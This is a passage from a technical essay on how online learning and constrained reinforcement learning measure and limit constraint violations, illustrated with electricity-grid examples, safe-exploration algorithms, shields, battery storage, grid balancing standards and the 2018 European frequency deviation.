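Positive-part violation is 10 whether the overloads alternate with quiet hours or are consecutive. Squaring the violations or adding a cap would not distinguish the two cases either, because only the running balance depends on the order of the hours. If the load is 1 megawatt-hour below the limit in all other hours, the balance peaks at 1 for the alternating overloads and at 10 for the consecutive ones. But ten quiet hours beforehand would lower the second peak to 0, even though extra quiet hours do not further cool a transformer that is already at its normal temperature.

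Bounds that hold throughout the run help only at the start. After 9,900 hours without a violation, even the √t bound from *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* allows a total violation of 100 megawatt-hours over the next 100 hours, which is enough for an overload of 1 megawatt-hour in every one of them.

The utility could instead let g_t measure how far the transformer's temperature is above the damage point. Only the consecutive overloads would then add to the total violation. But the temperature depends on earlier decisions, so theorems that treat each round separately no longer apply. The temperature has to become part of the state in a Markov decision process, with an episode long enough to include warming and cooling.

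### Who bears the shortage

If 1,000 households share a total shortage of 100 megawatt-hours equally, each loses 100 kilowatt-hours. If the same ten households bear all of it, each loses 10,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American home uses in a year. The total is the same in both cases, and if the hourly shortages are also the same, so are their timing and the sum of their squares.

To prevent this, the utility can give each district its own constraint and judge itself by the district with the highest total. A limit of 10 megawatt-hours for each of ten districts still allows 100 overall, but no district can bear more than 10. Within a district, the same few streets could still lose power every time. Smaller groups reduce this problem but add constraints, and theorems usually become weaker as the number of constraints grows.

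Equal shortages can also do unequal harm. A kilowatt-hour matters more to someone on a home ventilator than to someone heating a pool. The utility could count each of the ventilator's kilowatt-hours a thousand times, but someone has to choose that weight, and a larger weight weakens the guarantee. If a theorem limits total violation to √T when constraint values are at most 1, the limit becomes 1,000√T when they are at most 1,000. After 10,000 hours, that limit is 100,000 units of harm, which would allow the ventilator to go without 100 kilowatt-hours.

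### Harm that cannot be undone

Müller and colleagues argue for positive-part violation with the example of a vehicle that crashes into a wall. Driving very carefully in the next episode does not make up for the crash, so slack should not cancel it. Zuo and colleagues make a similar point about automated anesthesia, where a few severe breaches can cause irreversible harm. Both are right that net violation is unsuitable here, but a sublinear bound on total positive-part violation still permits crashes, provided they become rarer.

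Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that sublinear regret is a sensible goal only if catastrophe is impossible, because it allows any number of mistakes, however costly, as long as the average regret tends to zero. The same objection applies to constraint violations. Suppose each breach has a 1% chance of destroying equipment that the utility cannot replace, and the number of breaches is √T after T hours. After 10,000 hours there have been 100 breaches, and the probability that the equipment has survived is 0.99^100, or 37%. After a million hours there have been 1,000 breaches, and the probability is 0.004%. Destruction has become almost certain even though the average number of breaches per hour has fallen to a tenth of what it was.

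A constant total would not be enough either, because ten breaches over a run of any length would still leave a 10% chance of destruction. Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round to get the chance of avoiding it altogether, and compare the result with a human mentor's. They want the difference to shrink to zero as the planned length of the run grows. This is possible even though risk can only build up during a run, because an agent with a longer run ahead can be more careful from the start.

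A disaster that ends the run can also keep the total violation low. Suppose the utility falls 100 megawatt-hours short in its tenth hour and the grid collapses permanently. If nobody records any demand after that, g_t is zero for the remaining 9,990 hours. The total is 100 and the average is 0.01, the same as for a utility that supplied power for all 10,000 hours with a hundred small shortages.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes the same flaw in some definitions of regret. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. If regret compares the agent's reward only with the best it could still get from where it ended up, an agent in Hell has no further regret, because all its actions are equally bad.

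The utility can avoid this by continuing to count the demand it would have had to serve. At 150 megawatt-hours an hour, the collapse adds about 1.5 million to the total. The measure now reflects the harm, but no algorithm can guarantee a small total if a single untested decision might cause the collapse.

Tightening the threshold makes breaches less likely. If the utility in the running example commits 10 megawatt-hours more than it expects to need, it pays $300 more per hour while its second plant has capacity to spare, and it avoids any shortage caused by underestimating demand by up to that amount. Larger underestimates still cause shortages. Zuo and colleagues also use a safety margin, which is largest at the start, when the agent has the least information, and then shrinks. The margin also reduces reward. Their regret bound is of order T^(5/6), or about 2,150 after 10,000 episodes with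 constants ignored, compared with 100 for the usual √T.

Plaut and colleagues' own remedy is to let the agent ask the mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. They assume that an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, and that the agent could learn the mentor's policy if catastrophe were impossible. Under these assumptions, their 2025 paper proves that both the extra risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help tend to zero. The bound on requests grows with how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. With one number and 10,000 rounds, it is about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten numbers it is about 6,600, so the agent may need help in two thirds of all rounds. The 2024 paper shows that if nothing limits how complicated the mentor's policy can be, then in the worst case an agent that can ask for help still either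 keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

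## Can an agent satisfy unknown constraints in every episode?

Ding and Lavaei's claim that an agent may be unable to meet its constraint in every episode is an argument from ignorance, with three premises:

- The agent does not know the constraint when it acts.
- Some of the available actions breach it.
- Nothing the agent knows in advance separates those actions from the safe ones.

If all of this is true, no algorithm can rule out a breach, and a standard that forbids every breach would fail every agent.

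### Two power lines

Suppose a utility has to send power over one of two lines. It knows that one of them will overheat if used, but not which one. If it picks the northern line with probability p, its chance of overheating a line is p if the northern line is the unsafe one and 1 − p if the southern line is. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, so no algorithm can guarantee a risk below 50% in the first hour. The unsafe line never changes in this example, so the argument applies to fixed constraints too.

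But this justifies very little violation. If the utility can see a line overheat, it switches lines after one bad hour and never breaches the constraint again. If only one of twenty lines is safe, the utility finds it after at most 19 bad hours.

Noise makes detection slower. If a line is overloaded by an amount Δ and each reading is off by about 1, the utility needs roughly 1/Δ² readings to notice, and by then the violation adds up to about 1/Δ. An overload of 0.1 takes about 100 hours to detect, for a total violation of about 10. The total keeps growing with the length of the run only if the overload is too small to detect sooner. For example, an overload of 1/√T takes all T rounds to notice and adds up to √T. So when a constraint is fixed and unsafe actions breach it clearly, ignorance of the constraint justifies only a limited amount of violation while the agent learns. It justifies endless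 violation only if the constraint keeps changing, as when a coin toss picks the bad line every hour.

### Starting from something safe

Most research on avoiding violations altogether assumes that the agent can already identify at least one safe action. Chaudhary and Kalathil (2022), in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints*, state that without further assumptions an agent cannot satisfy an unknown constraint from the first step. They assume that the agent starts out knowing one safe action and the margin by which that action satisfies the constraint. They consider this realistic because most real systems already run on some cautious rule and have data from it. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, make the same assumption for one of their algorithms and point out that many applications have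 a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraints.

The utility with three plants also has a safe action. If it commits all 195 megawatt-hours every hour, it covers any demand up to that amount without learning anything about demand. This costs $4,535 an hour, compared with $2,585 for 150 megawatt-hours. The utility risks shortages because avoiding them is expensive, and not knowing demand only determines how often they occur. The argument is stronger if a surplus also counts as a breach, because committing everything is then unsafe whenever demand is low.

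An agent that only repeats one safe action learns little, so it also has to try others. To choose them safely, Chaudhary and Kalathil use a limit on how steeply the constraint can change as the action changes. Suppose a control setting loads a line to 80 megawatts, the line can carry 100, and moving the control by one unit changes the load by at most 4 megawatts. The utility can then move the control by up to 5 units in either direction without overloading the line. If its readings show that each unit changes the load by at most 2 megawatts, it can move the control by up to 10 units.

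In Chaudhary and Kalathil's algorithm, the agent tries small random variations of the safe action for the first T^(2/3) rounds, which is about 460 rounds when T is 10,000. It then estimates the constraint and, for the rest of the run, takes only actions that would be safe under every estimate consistent with the data. With high probability, no action breaches the constraint. Regret is of order T^(2/3), compared with √T for methods that allow breaches. The constraint must stay fixed in this model, although the costs may change arbitrarily.

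### Pessimistic exploration

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent has to learn both what its actions cost and where they lead. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced OptPess-LP, the first algorithm to learn both with no violation in any episode and regret of order √K over K episodes. The algorithm starts from a known safe policy with a known expected cost.

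The algorithm keeps a confidence interval around each estimated cost and uses the upper end as a pessimistic estimate. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many observations halve it. At first the intervals are so wide that no policy looks safe, including the one the agent knows is safe. The agent plays that policy and collects data until the policy's pessimistic cost estimate falls below the midpoint between its known cost and the limit.

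Suppose the limit is 5 and the safe policy has a cost of 3, so the midpoint is 4. Once the pessimistic cost of the safe policy is just under 4, the agent can start to mix in other policies. If an untested policy has a pessimistic cost of 10, the agent can play it with probability 1/6, because 5/6 × 4 + 1/6 × 10 = 5. Each trial narrows the interval. When the new policy's pessimistic cost falls to 7, the agent can play it with probability 1/3, and at 5 it can play it every time. The set of permitted policies therefore grows, starting with the safe one.

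Pessimism alone could stop the agent from ever trying unfamiliar actions, because they have the widest intervals, so OptPess-LP also adds a bonus to their estimated reward. In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) found in simulations that this was not enough, as OptPess-LP kept returning to the safe policy for long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE, adds a second kind of optimism. It plans with the most favorable model of the environment that fits the data, while keeping its cost estimates high enough to cover any error this causes. Yu and colleagues (2024) refined these cost estimates in their algorithm DOPE+.

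All three algorithms need to run the safe policy for a long time at the start. The table gives the bounds on how long, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and m the margin between the cost of the safe policy and the limit. The last column evaluates the bounds for five states, five actions, five steps and a margin of 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

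| Algorithm | Length of the safe start | Episodes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H⁴S³A/m² | 391,000 |
| DOPE | H⁴S²A/m² | 78,000 |
| DOPE+ | H³S²A/m² | 16,000 |

If an episode is a day, these are about 1,070, 214 and 43 years. Halving the margin quadruples each of them. The main term of each regret bound also exceeds the largest possible regret until about the same number of episodes have passed, so until then the theorems guarantee safety but nothing about reward.

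A utility that has run its safe policy for years could count those data toward the start. The algorithms also do better in practice than these figures suggest. Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on a small problem with three states and on a simulated video stream with a limit on the use of a fast connection. The safe policy used only a fifth of the permitted cost. DOPE never violated the constraint and moved on from the safe policy fairly soon, while an algorithm by Efroni and colleagues that permits violations violated the constraint many times. Yu and colleagues ran DOPE and DOPE+ for 200,000 episodes of 30 steps on a version of the three-state problem. Neither violated the constraint, and DOPE+ had lower regret.

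"Zero violation" in these theorems means zero with high probability. DOPE's guarantee holds with probability 1 − 5δ and DOPE+'s with probability 1 − 14δ, for a δ the user chooses. If δ is 0.01, the chance of a run without any violation is at least 95% for DOPE and 86% for DOPE+. Choosing a smaller δ raises the bounds only slightly, because they depend on δ only logarithmically.

These methods solve a linear program that grows with the number of states, so they become impractical when there are too many states to list. Kitamura and colleagues (2025) instead describe each state and action by a fixed number of features. Their agent returns to the safe policy only when its own estimates leave it unsure whether that policy is safe. For episodes of one step, they prove that the number of such returns grows only with the logarithm of K. The regret bound no longer depends on the number of states,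 but it is large. With five features, five steps per episode and a margin of 1, the bound takes about 49 million episodes to fall below the largest possible regret, again ignoring constants.

### What safety costs in regret

Liu and colleagues find that their regret bound is about H/m times as large as the bounds for algorithms that allow violations. With five steps, it is about five times as large when the margin is 1 and about fifty times as large when the margin is 0.1.

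Stradi and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose positive-part violation grows more slowly than √T must, on some problems, have regret of at least order √T/ρ, where ρ is the largest margin by which any policy satisfies the constraints.

Suppose, for example, that an option earns 1 more per round than the safe policy, and its cost is either exactly at the limit or 0.01 above it. In 10,000 noisy rounds, the agent cannot reliably tell which. To be safe in both cases, it has to use the safe policy often enough to offset a possible excess of 0.01. If the safe policy is below the limit by a margin of 0.1, that takes 0.01/0.11, or about 9%, of the rounds, and if the option was within the limit all along, the agent has given up about 900 in reward unnecessarily. With a margin of 1, it gives up only about 100. Kitamura and colleagues list as an open question whether a safe agent can avoid this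 dependence on the margin, but Stradi and colleagues' result seems to rule that out even with one state and one constraint.

### If no safe policy is known

Stradi and colleagues also consider the case where some policy has a margin but the agent does not know which. The agent can spend a limited number of episodes looking for one and then act safely, which keeps its positive-part violation below a constant however long the run. This matches the example of the two power lines, where the only breaches come from learning. But the bound on the search exceeds 500 million episodes with a margin of 1, five steps and δ = 0.05.

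Liu and colleagues give an algorithm for a similar case, in which the agent knows the margin by which some policy satisfies the constraints, but not which policy it is. They prove only that net violation stays below a constant.

If the agent knows only that some policy satisfies the constraint, possibly with no margin, Stradi and colleagues' bound on positive-part violation is of order √T. The bound again depends on the length of the run because some breaches may be too small for the agent to detect.

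### Safe episodes and safe steps

Most of these guarantees limit the expected cost of an episode, so they allow random choices like the utility's morning coin toss. Stradi and colleagues' algorithm, for agents with a known safe policy, chooses at random in each episode between that policy and one it is still learning about. Suppose an episode has ten steps that cost at most 1 each, the limit is 5 and the safe policy costs 2. In the first episode, the agent plays the safe policy with probability 5/8 and the untested one with probability 3/8. Even if the untested policy costs 10, the expected cost is 5/8 × 2 + 3/8 × 10 = 5, so the episode counts as safe. But the agent has a 3/8 chance of running a policy that could cost twice the limit. That is acceptable if the limit is on average fuel use, but not if a cost of 10 means a burnt-out transformer.

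A limit on every step is stricter. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) compare each action's average cost with a threshold and add up the excesses, so a step below the threshold cannot offset one above it. An action may also be unsafe because of where it leads. For example, discharging a battery at five o'clock may breach no limit then but leave the utility unable to cover demand at six. Zuo and colleagues therefore work backward from the last step. They call an action safe if its average cost is within the threshold and every state it might lead to still has a safe action.

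Their agent knows that a safe policy exists from the starting state, but not what it is, so the paper bounds the violation instead of ruling it out. With five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the bound after 10,000 episodes is about 5,600, or 0.11 per step, ignoring constants and logarithms. If every action above the threshold exceeds it by at least some fixed amount, the total violation grows only with powers of the logarithm of K, the number of episodes. Zuo and colleagues report that earlier methods with no violation at any step relied on known safe actions or policies, as the methods for whole episodes do.

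### When the constraint drifts

All the zero-violation results above are for constraints that stay the same, at least on average. Stradi and colleagues let the losses change arbitrarily but draw the constraint costs from one fixed distribution, although they write that their algorithms can handle "general non-stationary environments".

Pessimistic exploration fails when constraints drift because it treats old observations as if they were new. Suppose a utility estimates the safe load of a line from hourly readings that are typically off by 10 megawatts. If the safe load is constant, the average of the last n readings is almost certainly within about 20/√n megawatts of it, or 0.2 megawatts for 10,000 readings. But if the safe load falls by 0.02 megawatts an hour, the average of 10,000 readings is about 100 megawatts too high. A pessimistic estimate that subtracts only 0.2 megawatts from that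 average is still far above the safe load.

If the utility knows that the limit moves by at most 0.02 megawatts an hour, it can estimate the limit from recent readings alone. With the last 100 readings, noise contributes an error of about 2 megawatts and drift about 1. Using fewer readings increases the error from noise and using more increases the error from drift, so the smallest safety margin it can use is about 3 megawatts. It has to keep that margin forever, whereas for a fixed constraint the margin could shrink toward zero. It also has to keep measuring, because a load 20 megawatts below the limit today could be unsafe after 1,000 hours.

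A policy can also be safe without relying on data that can go out of date. If the utility commits 195 megawatt-hours, it covers any demand up to 195, however quickly demand changes. This requires only working plants and an upper limit on demand.

### Shields

Another way to prevent breaches is to use a *shield*, a separate mechanism that checks each action just before the agent takes it and replaces any it predicts to be unsafe. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), shields often depend on extra knowledge, such as a model of the environment, a predefined safe set or a supervisor.

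Some recent shields adapt to change. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates hidden features of the environment from the agent's observations and adjusts both the policy and the shield without retraining. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) tracks how much of a total cost budget remains and converts the remainder into limits on individual actions.

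Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, uses a simple formula to set a threshold for each step. The Constraint Projection Safety Shield divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps, then lowers the result when the surroundings look risky, for example in dense or quickly changing traffic. If the proposed action would exceed this threshold, the shield substitutes a safer one.

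Suppose a utility may be short by 12 megawatt-hours over a 24-hour day. The threshold starts at 0.5 megawatt-hours per hour. If there are no shortages for 23 hours, all 12 megawatt-hours are available in the last hour, unless the adjustment for risk lowers the threshold. The formula keeps the total within the budget but can still allow one large shortage. An action that stays within the threshold never uses more than an equal share of the remaining budget, so the threshold for the next step is at least as high. Tomashevskiy writes that the shield becomes stricter as the agent uses up its budget, but the budget has this effect only after an action uses more of it than predicted.

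Tomashevskiy tested the shield on four simulated driving tasks, with traffic conditions that ranged from stable to strongly changing. The same learned policy had an average collision rate of 8.2% without the shield and 0.7% with it. With the shield, the rate was 0.15% in stable conditions and 1.0% in the most changeable ones. The shield clearly helped in these simulations, though there were few runs and their results varied a lot.

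The remaining collisions do not contradict the theory, which assumes that the shield can predict an action's cost before the agent takes it and always has an acceptable alternative. A car can often meet these assumptions by measuring the distance to the next car and braking. A utility that commits power before it knows demand has no comparable measurement, so the shield cannot predict whether 150 megawatt-hours will be enough.

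### Where the premises hold

The table assumes that some available actions breach the constraint, since otherwise there would be nothing to avoid.

| Setting | Constraint unknown before acting? | Safe action known? | Unavoidable breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed constraint, no prior knowledge | Yes | No | Some while learning |
| Fixed constraint, safe policy with a known margin | Yes | Yes | None, with high probability |
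| Drift within a known limit, safe policy with a known margin | Yes | Yes, while the margin covers the drift | None until the margin runs out |
| Arbitrary changes, one action always safe | Yes | Yes | None |
| Arbitrary changes, no action known to be safe | Yes | No | Possibly some throughout the run |
| Shield with accurate predictions and a safe alternative | No | Yes | None |

Ding and Lavaei's agent starts without a safe policy, so in their model it cannot rule out constraint violations. But a utility with enough spare capacity does have a safe policy if only shortages count as violations. In that case, the reason to accept some shortages is that avoiding them costs money.

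## When a surplus makes up for a shortage in an energy system

Ding and Lavaei's other reason is that supply and demand need only balance in the long run. This reason does not depend on what the agent knows. Suppose a utility is 10 megawatt-hours short on Monday and 10 over on Tuesday. The surplus makes up for the shortage only if Monday's customers can wait until Tuesday for their electricity. If the surplus comes first, something has to store it until customers need it.

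A utility that produces too much every day also has a net violation of zero, because the formula counts every surplus as slack. To require a balance between supply and demand, the utility needs a second constraint that counts a surplus as a violation. The sum of g_t then has to end near zero, instead of anywhere below it. A power grid needs both constraints because too much power can shut it down, as can too little.

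### Why a grid has to balance every second

In an alternating-current grid, the generators in conventional power plants turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current, which is 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. When customers draw more power than the plants supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls, while a surplus speeds them up.

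ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, describes how a grid recovers from a frequency deviation. The inertia of the grid's machines slows the change at first. Fast reserves then stop it, typically within 30 seconds, but leave the frequency slightly off target. Slower reserves bring it back to 50 hertz, usually following instructions that a control computer updates every 4 to 10 seconds. Operators in continental Europe have 15 minutes to restore the frequency.

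If the reserves are too small, automatic switches cut off customers to save the rest of the grid. In Britain this starts when the frequency falls to 48.8 hertz, according to National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019). The first stage should disconnect 5% of demand, and later stages more if the frequency keeps falling. On the Continent, all generators and devices would disconnect at 47.5 or 52.5 hertz, according to ENTSO-E's *Continuing frequency deviation in the Continental European Power System originating in Serbia/Kosovo* (2018).

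The spinning machines store very little energy. We can estimate roughly how much from the British power cut of 9 August 2019, when the grid lost 1,131 megawatts of supply almost at once. National Grid ESO found that the frequency may have fallen by 0.125 hertz per second or more in parts of the country. The energy of a spinning machine is proportional to the square of its speed, so if the machines hold energy E and the shortage is P, the frequency f falls at a rate of P·f/(2E). If f is 50 hertz and falls by 0.125 hertz per second across the whole grid, E is 1,131 × 50 / (2 × 0.125), or about 226,000 megawatt-seconds, which is 63 megawatt-hours.

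Most of this energy is unavailable. By the time the frequency falls to 48.8 hertz, the machines have released 1 − (48.8/50)², or 4.7%, of their energy, about 3 megawatt-hours. Britain was using about 29,000 megawatts at the time, so 3 megawatt-hours would have met total demand for a third of a second. Without reserves, the shortage of 1,131 megawatts would have used up those 3 megawatt-hours in less than ten seconds.

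Reserves do not carry surpluses forward either, because they are mostly spare generating capacity, and producing too much yesterday does not give a utility more spare capacity today.

Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, conclude that most constraints in power systems must hold at every instant. They list the power balance at each point of the network, equipment ratings and storage capacity among these hard limits. They say limits on totals or averages suit planning, storage and scheduling flexible loads, where a brief deviation does no harm if the average stays safe, but warn that such limits may not capture every safety requirement.

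### What a battery changes

Suppose the utility from the eight-hour example has a battery that can hold 5 megawatt-hours and starts with 4. The utility covers each shortage from the battery and charges the battery with each surplus. The table gives the charge at the end of each hour, first for a battery without losses and then for one that stores only 90% of the energy that goes in.

| Hour | Shortage g_t | Running balance | Charge, no losses | Charge, 90% efficiency | Unserved, 90% efficiency |
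|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 7 | −2 | −1 | 5 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3.4 | 0 |

The lossless battery covers every shortage. It is empty after the third hour and full after the seventh, so it has no spare capacity. At 90% efficiency, the surplus of 1 megawatt-hour in the second hour adds only 0.9 megawatt-hours to the battery, so customers go without 0.1 megawatt-hours in the third hour.

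The less efficient battery ends with 3.4 megawatt-hours instead of 4. If the same eight hours repeat, it runs out sooner, and customers go without 0.7 megawatt-hours in the second cycle and in every later one. This happens because each cycle has 7 megawatt-hours of shortages and 7 of surpluses, but only 6.3 of the surplus survives storage. After 10,000 hours, the utility has failed to supply about 874 megawatt-hours of demand, although its net violation is still zero. To prevent these shortfalls in the long run, it would need surpluses of at least 7/0.9, or about 7.8 megawatt-hours per cycle.

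For a lossless battery, the general condition follows from one line of arithmetic. Let s₀ be the starting charge, C the capacity and G_t the running balance after hour t. Each shortage lowers the charge by its own size and each surplus raises it, so the charge after hour t is s₀ − G_t. It cannot be below zero or above C, which means that

s₀ − C ≤ G_t ≤ s₀ in every hour.

The running balance must always stay inside this window. In the example, the window runs from −1 to 4, exactly the range the running balance covers.

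Even when the final sum is zero, demand can go unserved, depending on the order of the hours. If all the shortages come first, the running balance rises to 7 and the battery runs out with 3 megawatt-hours of demand unserved. If all the surpluses come first, the battery has room for only 1 of the 7 megawatt-hours, so it holds 5 when the shortages begin and 2 megawatt-hours of demand go unserved. The running balance never rises above zero in this second case, so even an algorithm that kept net violation at zero after every hour would not have protected customers.

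The lower edge of the window is less strict if the utility can discard surpluses. A full battery is then acceptable, but the discarded energy is not available for the next shortage. The utility can cover every hour if the running balance never exceeds s₀ and no run of consecutive hours has a net shortage above C. In the example, the run with the largest net shortage is the first three hours, at 4 megawatt-hours. A battery that holds 4 megawatt-hours and starts full would therefore be enough, provided it can discharge fast enough. A battery that can deliver only 2 megawatts would leave 1 megawatt-hour unserved in the first hour, however much charge it had.

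Most long-run theorems do not guarantee that the balance stays within a fixed range. A bound of √T on net violation allows the net shortage to keep growing, so a utility that relied on the bound would have to keep buying batteries. The bound also does not limit surpluses.

For simplicity, Ding and Lavaei assume that every episode in their model starts in the same state. If an episode is a day and the state includes the battery's charge, the battery has the same charge every morning, whatever happened the day before. A surplus can then help customers later the same day, but not the next day. In the formula for net violation, however, it can still cancel the next day's shortage.

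### How grid bodies measure balance

Organizations that oversee power grids have had to decide which deviations may cancel each other out. They use several measures, each resembling one of the mathematical totals.

| Measure | Mathematical counterpart | Can good periods cancel bad ones? |
|---|---|---|
| CPS1 (North America) | Net violation over 12 months | Yes |
| BAAL (North America) | Limit on consecutive violating rounds | No |
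| Time error correction | Running balance kept inside a window | Yes |
| Minutes outside the frequency range (Europe) | Number of violating rounds | No |
| Expected unserved energy | Expected positive-part violation | No |

CPS1 and BAAL come from *Real Power Balancing Control Performance*, a standard of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It applies to the operators who balance supply and demand in each area of a grid. For CPS1, an operator takes the area's imbalance each minute, converted from megawatts to hertz, and multiplies it by the whole grid's deviation from its scheduled frequency. The product is positive if the area makes the deviation worse, for example by being short of power while the frequency is low, and negative if the area helps correct it. The average product over twelve months may be at most ε², where ε is 0.018 hertz for the eastern grid. NERC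 expresses this as a score, which is 100% for an area at the limit.

Suppose an area is 180 megawatts short, which converts to 0.036 hertz for that area, while the frequency is also 0.036 hertz too low. The product of these two values for that minute is 4ε². Three minutes in perfect balance bring the average back down to ε². If g_t is the product minus ε², CPS1 requires the sum of g_t over a year to be zero or less, which means zero net violation. A surplus helps the area only when the frequency is low, and counts against it when the frequency is high.

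The Balancing Authority ACE Limit (BAAL) prevents an area from offsetting a very bad hour with a good year. An area may not exceed the limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes, and the limit tightens as the frequency moves further from its target. In the example, the area may be 405 megawatts short when the frequency is 0.036 hertz low, but only 270 megawatts short when it is 0.054 hertz low. The product from CPS1 is 9ε² in both cases, so CPS1 limits the average of this product and BAAL limits how long it can exceed 9ε².

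Each rule restricts behavior that the other allows. An area could satisfy BAAL while repeatedly exceeding the limit for 30 minutes and returning within it for one. But under CPS1, the area would need at least four hours of perfect balance to offset each of those half-hours, or a shorter time spent helping the grid. When FERC approved the standard in 2015, it asked NERC to study whether BAAL led to swings and unscheduled power flows that could push the network past its operating limits. BAAL was still in use a decade later, and the *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* from WECC, which monitors the western grid, tracks operation outside it.

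European rules allow the frequency in continental Europe to be more than 0.05 hertz from its target for at most 15,000 minutes a year, or 2.9% of the time. ENTSO-E reports 13,922 such minutes for 2025. The grid exceeded the limit in 2023, mostly because the frequency was too high for long periods that spring. The Nordic grid has the same limit on minutes but a range twice as wide. Its frequency was outside this range for about 5,100 minutes in 2025, according to Fingrid's *Main grid transmission reliability rate excellent in 2025* (2026).

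A minute at 0.051 hertz from the target counts as much as a minute at 0.5, so operators need other rules for large or long deviations. Under ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2024), a state of alert begins when the frequency has been more than 0.1 hertz off for over five minutes, or more than 0.05 hertz off for over fifteen. Each control area also has yearly limits on its average imbalance per quarter-hour, which may be outside a narrow range in 30% of quarter-hours and outside a wider one in 5%. ENTSO-E adds that operators must not exploit these limits to hold or use fewer reserves. A learning agent that maximizes reward subject to a limit on violations does exploit the limit, because it uses all the violation permitted if that increases its reward.

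Planners use expected unserved energy, the measure closest to what customers experience, to judge whether a region has enough power plants. They simulate many possible years with different weather, demand and breakdowns, add up the unmet demand in each year, and average the totals. A surplus cannot cancel a shortage in another hour or another simulated year, so this measure is as strict as the strictest of the four totals in the two-day example.

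The permitted level, however, is above zero. Australia's reliability standard, for example, limits expected unserved energy to a small share of demand. Suppose the utility may leave 0.01% of demand unserved. With an average demand of 150 megawatt-hours per hour, this allows 0.015 megawatt-hours per hour, or about 131 a year, and the permitted total grows in proportion to time. If g_t measures the shortage in each hour, any sublinear bound on positive-part violation eventually meets such a standard. Ignoring constants, a bound of √T meets it after about six months, but a bound of T^(3/4) takes about 2,250 years.

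A standard of this kind also admits what the argument from long-run balance leaves out, namely that the shortages are real losses.

### The European energy deficit of 2018

Time error correction is the measure closest to long-run balance. Some clocks, such as those in ovens and radio alarms, keep time by counting the cycles of the current. When the frequency is 49.996 hertz instead of 50, they lose 0.004/50 of a second every second. Such a clock's error is therefore a running total of all past frequency deviations, so a period of high frequency can cancel a period of low frequency.

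In early 2018 this balance went far into deficit. From mid-January, a political dispute between Serbia and Kosovo led the control area of Serbia, Macedonia and Montenegro to supply too little power. By March 6, ENTSO-E put the missing energy at 113,000 megawatt-hours and the average frequency at 49.996 hertz. Clocks across the Continent were almost six minutes slow. At that frequency a clock loses six minutes in about 52 days, which roughly matches the time since mid-January.

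Two days later, ENTSO-E announced in *Deviations affecting frequency in Continental Europe have ceased* (2018) that the next step was to return the missing energy. During March, grid operators kept the average frequency at 50.01 hertz, according to ENTSO-E's *Frequency deviations* (2018), and by April 3 the clocks were right again. At that frequency, clocks take 21 days to recover six minutes.

A surplus made up for an earlier shortage across a continent over several weeks, but customers had not suffered from that shortage. Swissgrid (2018), the Swiss grid operator, saw no significant effect on the security of supply. The deficit averaged only about 94 megawatts. The energy stored in spinning machines could not have covered 113,000 megawatt-hours, so power plants elsewhere in Europe must have filled almost all of the gap as it arose. Supply matched demand in every second, at a slightly low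 frequency. In March, the operators made up the energy imbalance between areas and the six minutes that clocks had lost.

Making up the shortage did not end the dispute. The deviations resumed that summer, and ENTSO-E's *Frequency deviations in Continental Europe* (2018) reported in November that talks were continuing. According to ENTSO-E's *Technical report on the January 2019 significant frequency deviations in Continental Europe* (2019), the lasting deviation from the same area also affected the frequency on 10 January 2019, when other causes produced a much larger drop. A small shortage that is harmless by itself can use up margin that the grid needs for other disturbances.

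Under the ENTSO-E policy, operators ignore a clock error of up to 20 seconds. Beyond that, they shift the target frequency by 0.01 hertz, which recovers about 17 seconds a day. They may use larger shifts only if the error exceeds 60 seconds.

North American regulators, by contrast, have moved away from manual time corrections. If clocks are fast, operators can correct them only by running the grid below its normal frequency, which leaves less room before automatic switches start to cut off customers. NERC's *BAL-004-0 White Paper* (2015) concluded that manual corrections do not support reliability and recommended abolishing the standard for them. NERC told FERC that newer standards already kept the long-term average frequency close to 60 hertz. FERC agreed on 18 January 2017, as NAESB's *Status Report on the Reservation of WEQ-006 Manual Time Error Correction* (2017) records. The western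 grid had introduced its own automatic procedure in 2003, which WECC also valued as a fair way for areas to return unscheduled energy they had taken from one another.

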